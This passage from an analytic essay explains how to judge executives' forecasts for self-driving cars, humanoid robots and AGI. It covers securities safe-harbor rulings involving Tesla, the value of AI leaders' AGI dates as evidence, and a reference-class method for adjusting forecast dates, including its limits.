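American law makes it difficult to sue a listed company over a failed forecast. The rule is in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* and dates from 1995. As Brinker (2012) explains in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, the company is safe if any one of three conditions holds:

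- The speaker did not actually know that the statement was false.
- The statement was too unimportant to matter to investors.
- Meaningful warnings about what could go wrong came with it.

The protection has limits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a warning that a problem might happen does not count as meaningful if the company knows the problem has already begun.

Tesla has benefited from this rule more than once. In 2017 Musk said the company would be able to make 5,000 cars a week, and investors sued when it fell short. Factory staff had told him that the target was unreasonable. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* reports that an appeals court still ruled for Tesla in 2021, because disagreement inside a company does not prove an intention to deceive.

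A judge dismissed the investors' lawsuit over Musk's self-driving forecasts, finding most of the statements protected, too general or not false when he made them, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). It found that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not shown that Musk didn't honestly believe them. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer also counted in its favor. Musk had sold many shares, but he sold them after the bad news was out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's' *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

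Car buyers have had little more success. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) describes an order that let many Californian buyers sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. The order did not cover Musk's forecast that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out the order because the buyers could not show that they had all seen the claim. The ruling did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Two weeks later a court in Seoul rejected refund demands from 88 Tesla owners, holding that the Full Self-Driving package had never promised a car that needs no human, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol*.

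None of these courts decided that Musk's forecasts were sensible. The investors' case depended on whether he had lied, and an honest forecast can still be very bad. The law also encourages companies to publish the reasons a date might slip, and those warnings are often more informative than the interview in which the leader named the date.

### What insiders know

Leaders of AI companies see new models months before the public does. They also know how much computing power they have ordered for next year, and they see test results that their companies never publish. This information helps more with short-term forecasts than with long-term ones. A leader who has already tried the model that will come out in six months can forecast those six months very well, but has to extrapolate to 2030 much like everyone else.

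Insiders' records are roughly consistent with this. OpenAI's 2025 forecasts about small discoveries in 2026 came true, and so did Waymo's forecasts about which cities it would open next. But access to private test results doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, even a few months ahead. Krafcik had all of Waymo's results when he promised the Phoenix service, which arrived 21 months late.

Tesla told California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" when he came up with his dates, according to the Ninth Circuit in the investors' lawsuit. An outsider with a few years of data on how often the cars failed could have done the same.

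Budgets show what leaders believe better than interviews do, but as SoftBank's spending on Pepper showed, the belief can still be wrong.

### The dispute over leaders' AGI dates

80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, treats company leaders as one of five groups of experts on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the year by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI:

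| Group | Date of the forecast | 25% chance by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Reasons to exaggerate |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | Inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | 2029 | Mostly people already keen on AI |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 | Little knowledge of AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Chosen partly for their interest in AI |

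The five groups define AGI differently, and Metaculus's definition includes some robot skills. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to all of them. It argues that leaders have the best view of the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

Critics would drop the leaders from the list. They argue that the head of a company that needs billions of dollars from investors will predict an early date whatever the evidence, and that nobody asks tobacco executives whether cigarettes are safe. Defenders reply that a carmaker is a reasonable person to ask how fast cars will be in five years, and that a tobacco executive who had called cigarettes deadly would have been worth listening to.

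Both sides have a point, and some simple arithmetic shows how they fit together. A statement is evidence only if the speaker would be more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. If a leader would certainly say "AGI is near" in either case, hearing it changes nothing, as the critics claim. Now suppose the leader would say so 90% of the time if AGI is near and 60% of the time if it is not:

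odds before = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43

odds after = 0.43 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.64, or a chance of 39%

The early date moves the estimate only from 30% to 39%. But suppose the same leader has a 10% chance of saying AGI is far away if it is near, and a 40% chance if it is not. Hearing the leader say so divides the odds that AGI is near by four, which cuts the probability from 30% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but when any leader has a strong motive to name early dates, admitting a delay is better evidence than promising an early arrival. In 2019, for example, Ford's Hackett said that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive, which was unwelcome news for investors.

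Other forecasts suggest that incentives don't fully explain the dates leaders give. Honda had as much reason as any carmaker to promise a product, but it never gave a date for its household humanoid. After the chatbots of 2016 failed, software leaders mostly stopped predicting when conversational computers would arrive, although an early date would have pleased their investors. Leaders' dates therefore depend partly on what they see of the technology, which makes those dates weak evidence but not worthless.

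Some of the dispute is about which milestone a forecast refers to. In 2023 Amodei said that a model which seems like "a generally well educated human" during an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. In early 2025 he wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. His defenders are right that these are forecasts of two different things, though critics think he moved a single date back. Seeming well educated for an hour requires much less than doing original scientific research, and the chatbots of 2026 come close to the first standard but not the second.

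### Adjusting a date in five steps

A leader's date can be corrected in the same way as a student's thesis date, by looking at how similar forecasts turned out.

1. Write down the milestone, and decide whether it is a demonstration, a product or mass use. Note the day of the forecast and the last day on which it could still come true.
2. Choose a reference class, which is a set of similar past forecasts with known outcomes. The speakers should be the same kind of people, and the milestones should depend on the same kind of work.
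3. List the slip ratios of that class from lowest to highest.
4. Enter each open forecast at its minimum ratio. Any result that rests on open forecasts is then also a minimum.
5. Take the ratios a quarter of the way up the list, in the middle, and three quarters of the way up. Multiply the horizon by each of them and count from the day of the forecast.

adjusted date = day of forecast + horizon × slip ratio

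If the new forecast is wrong in the same way as the old ones, the milestone has about an even chance of arriving between the first and last of the three dates. The width of this range comes from the historical record because executives' own ranges are far too narrow.

Two reference classes show how this works. The first contains executives' nine forecasts about their own driverless cars and services, plus the forecasts for Toyota's household helpers and SoftBank's Pepper. Its eleven ratios are 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 3.1, 3.7 and 3.8, and seven of them are for open forecasts. The second contains thirteen forecasts about language software and the AI systems built on it: Gates's six about speech, IBM's about Watson, Altman's from 2021 and the five by AI company leaders since 2024. Its ratios are 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9, 1.9, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.8. Only two of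 the thirteen are open, and the three ratios of 0.9 are maximums.

### A humanoid and an AGI, worked through

On 3 December 2026 Musk said that Optimus could be in homes in roughly a year. We would leave this statement out of a count of his hits and misses because he said "could", but the method still works on it. If we assume he meant a product that does chores for an ordinary customer without a remote operator, and set the deadline at December 2027, the horizon is one year.

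Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI was two to three years from October 2026. The later end of that range gives a three-year horizon and a deadline of October 2029. AGI here has his own definition, a system with all human cognitive abilities, and a system built by any company counts.

| Reference class | Slip ratios used | Optimus in homes | AGI as Hassabis defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' own robots and driverless cars | 1.9, 2.1, 3.1 | Late 2028, January 2029, January 2030 | Mid-2032, early 2033, early 2036 |
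| Language software | 0.9, 1.4, 2.4 | Late 2027, spring 2028, spring 2029 | Mid-2029, end of 2030, late 2033 |

Changing the reference class from language software to robots moves the middle date for AGI by about two years, from the end of 2030 to early 2033. It moves the date for Optimus by only about eight months, because that forecast's horizon is so short.

Optimus clearly belongs with the robots. AGI in Hassabis's sense needs no body, so language software is the closer match. The robot class is also too pessimistic a comparison because each of its forecasts depended on a single company. The later dates fit better if AGI includes robot skills, as it does in Metaculus's definition. Giving the two classes equal total weight produces a middle ratio of 1.9 and a date of mid-2032.

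The dates in the robot row are minimums. More than half of the robot forecasts are still open, so their true median ratio could be far above 2.1. The median for the language forecasts would stay at 1.4 even if the two that are still open never came true.

Multiplying also works badly for very short horizons, because the work left on an unsolved problem is the same whether a leader says it will take one year or five. An alternative is to add the typical delay in years. The median delay for the robot class is at least 4.9 years, which would put Optimus in homes in late 2032 at the earliest. Multiplying by the median ratio from Musk's own self-driving forecasts, which is at least 5.2, gives early 2032. These dates seem more realistic than January 2029 for a product whose hands and software still need so much work.

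For AGI, multiplying and adding give nearly the same date. Adding the median delay in the language class, about a year, gives the fall of 2030, and multiplying gives the end of 2030.

### How the method can go wrong

Both reference classes are tiny. None of the eleven robot and car forecasts came true on time, but the next one could. Even if one in ten such forecasts came true on time, eleven independent ones would still have a nearly one-in-three chance of all missing their dates (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). In the language class, five of thirteen (38%) came true on time, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%.

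The forecasts are not independent either. Carmakers named dates between 2018 and 2021 partly because their competitors had done so, which means that several of them repeated one guess. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation r, then n forecasts contain as much information about the average error as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

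With eleven forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an assumption, the result is 11 ÷ 6, or fewer than two.

Leaders also repeat their own forecasts. Musk gave a timeline of "two years" in December 2015 and again at an AI conference in December 2017, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Has Been Promising Self-Driving Cars For 10 Years*. He forecast the same drive across the United States in 2016, 2017 and 2018. His middle ratio of 5.2 comes from nine such overlapping forecasts, so it is much less certain than it looks.

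Language models cause a similar problem in the other class. The seven forecasts that leaders made before 2020 have a median ratio of 1.9, while the six made since then have a median of about 1.2. The recent six all depend on the same technical advance, so they are closer to one case than to six. Using only the older forecasts moves the predicted date for Hassabis's AGI to mid-2032, and using only the newer ones moves it to the spring of 2030. Splitting the language class by date therefore changes the answer about as much as switching from language software to robots.

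The most serious objection is that the method would have failed when it mattered most. In March 2021, when Altman gave AI five years to learn to read legal documents and give medical advice, a careful reader could have looked up the older forecasts about language software, found the same middle ratio of 1.9 and calculated:

March 2021 + 5 years × 1.9 ≈ September 2030

GPT-4 could do both in March 2023, so the correction would have increased Altman's error from three years to seven and a half. Any ratio above 1 would have made his forecast less accurate.

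One possible safeguard is to adjust an insider's timeline less when an early version of the technology already works. Altman had GPT-3 in 2021, while Toyota had no robot that could look after a house in 2005. But this rule comes from hindsight, and it has failed at least once, since Tesla already had Autopilot when Musk predicted complete autonomy in two years.

A range for AGI is safer if it includes some dates before Hassabis's own, because four of the thirteen language forecasts, almost a third, came true before their deadlines. The range also needs regular updating. If Hassabis still says "two to three years" in October 2027, his expected date will be a year later than it was, while "one to two years" would leave it unchanged.
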